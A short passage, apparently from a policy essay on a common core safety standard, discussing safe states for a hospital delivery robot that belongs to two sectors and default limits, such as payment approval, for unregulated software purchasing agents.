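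A common core also needs a rule for products that belong to two sectors. A hospital delivery robot, for example, belongs to both machinery and healthcare. Standing still is usually safe for it, but not in front of an operating theatre when staff are rushing a patient in. Applying the stricter of the two sectors' time limits is easy, but the safe state has to suit the place where the robot works, so the hospital would need a say in choosing it.

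Software agents have the opposite problem, because many belong to no regulated sector. The omnibus lists agentic AI among the technologies in which assessment bodies can be designated as competent, but no product law sets values for a purchasing agent. The core standard would need defaults for such cases. For example, it could prohibit an agent from making an irreversible payment without approval unless its owner has set a spending limit.
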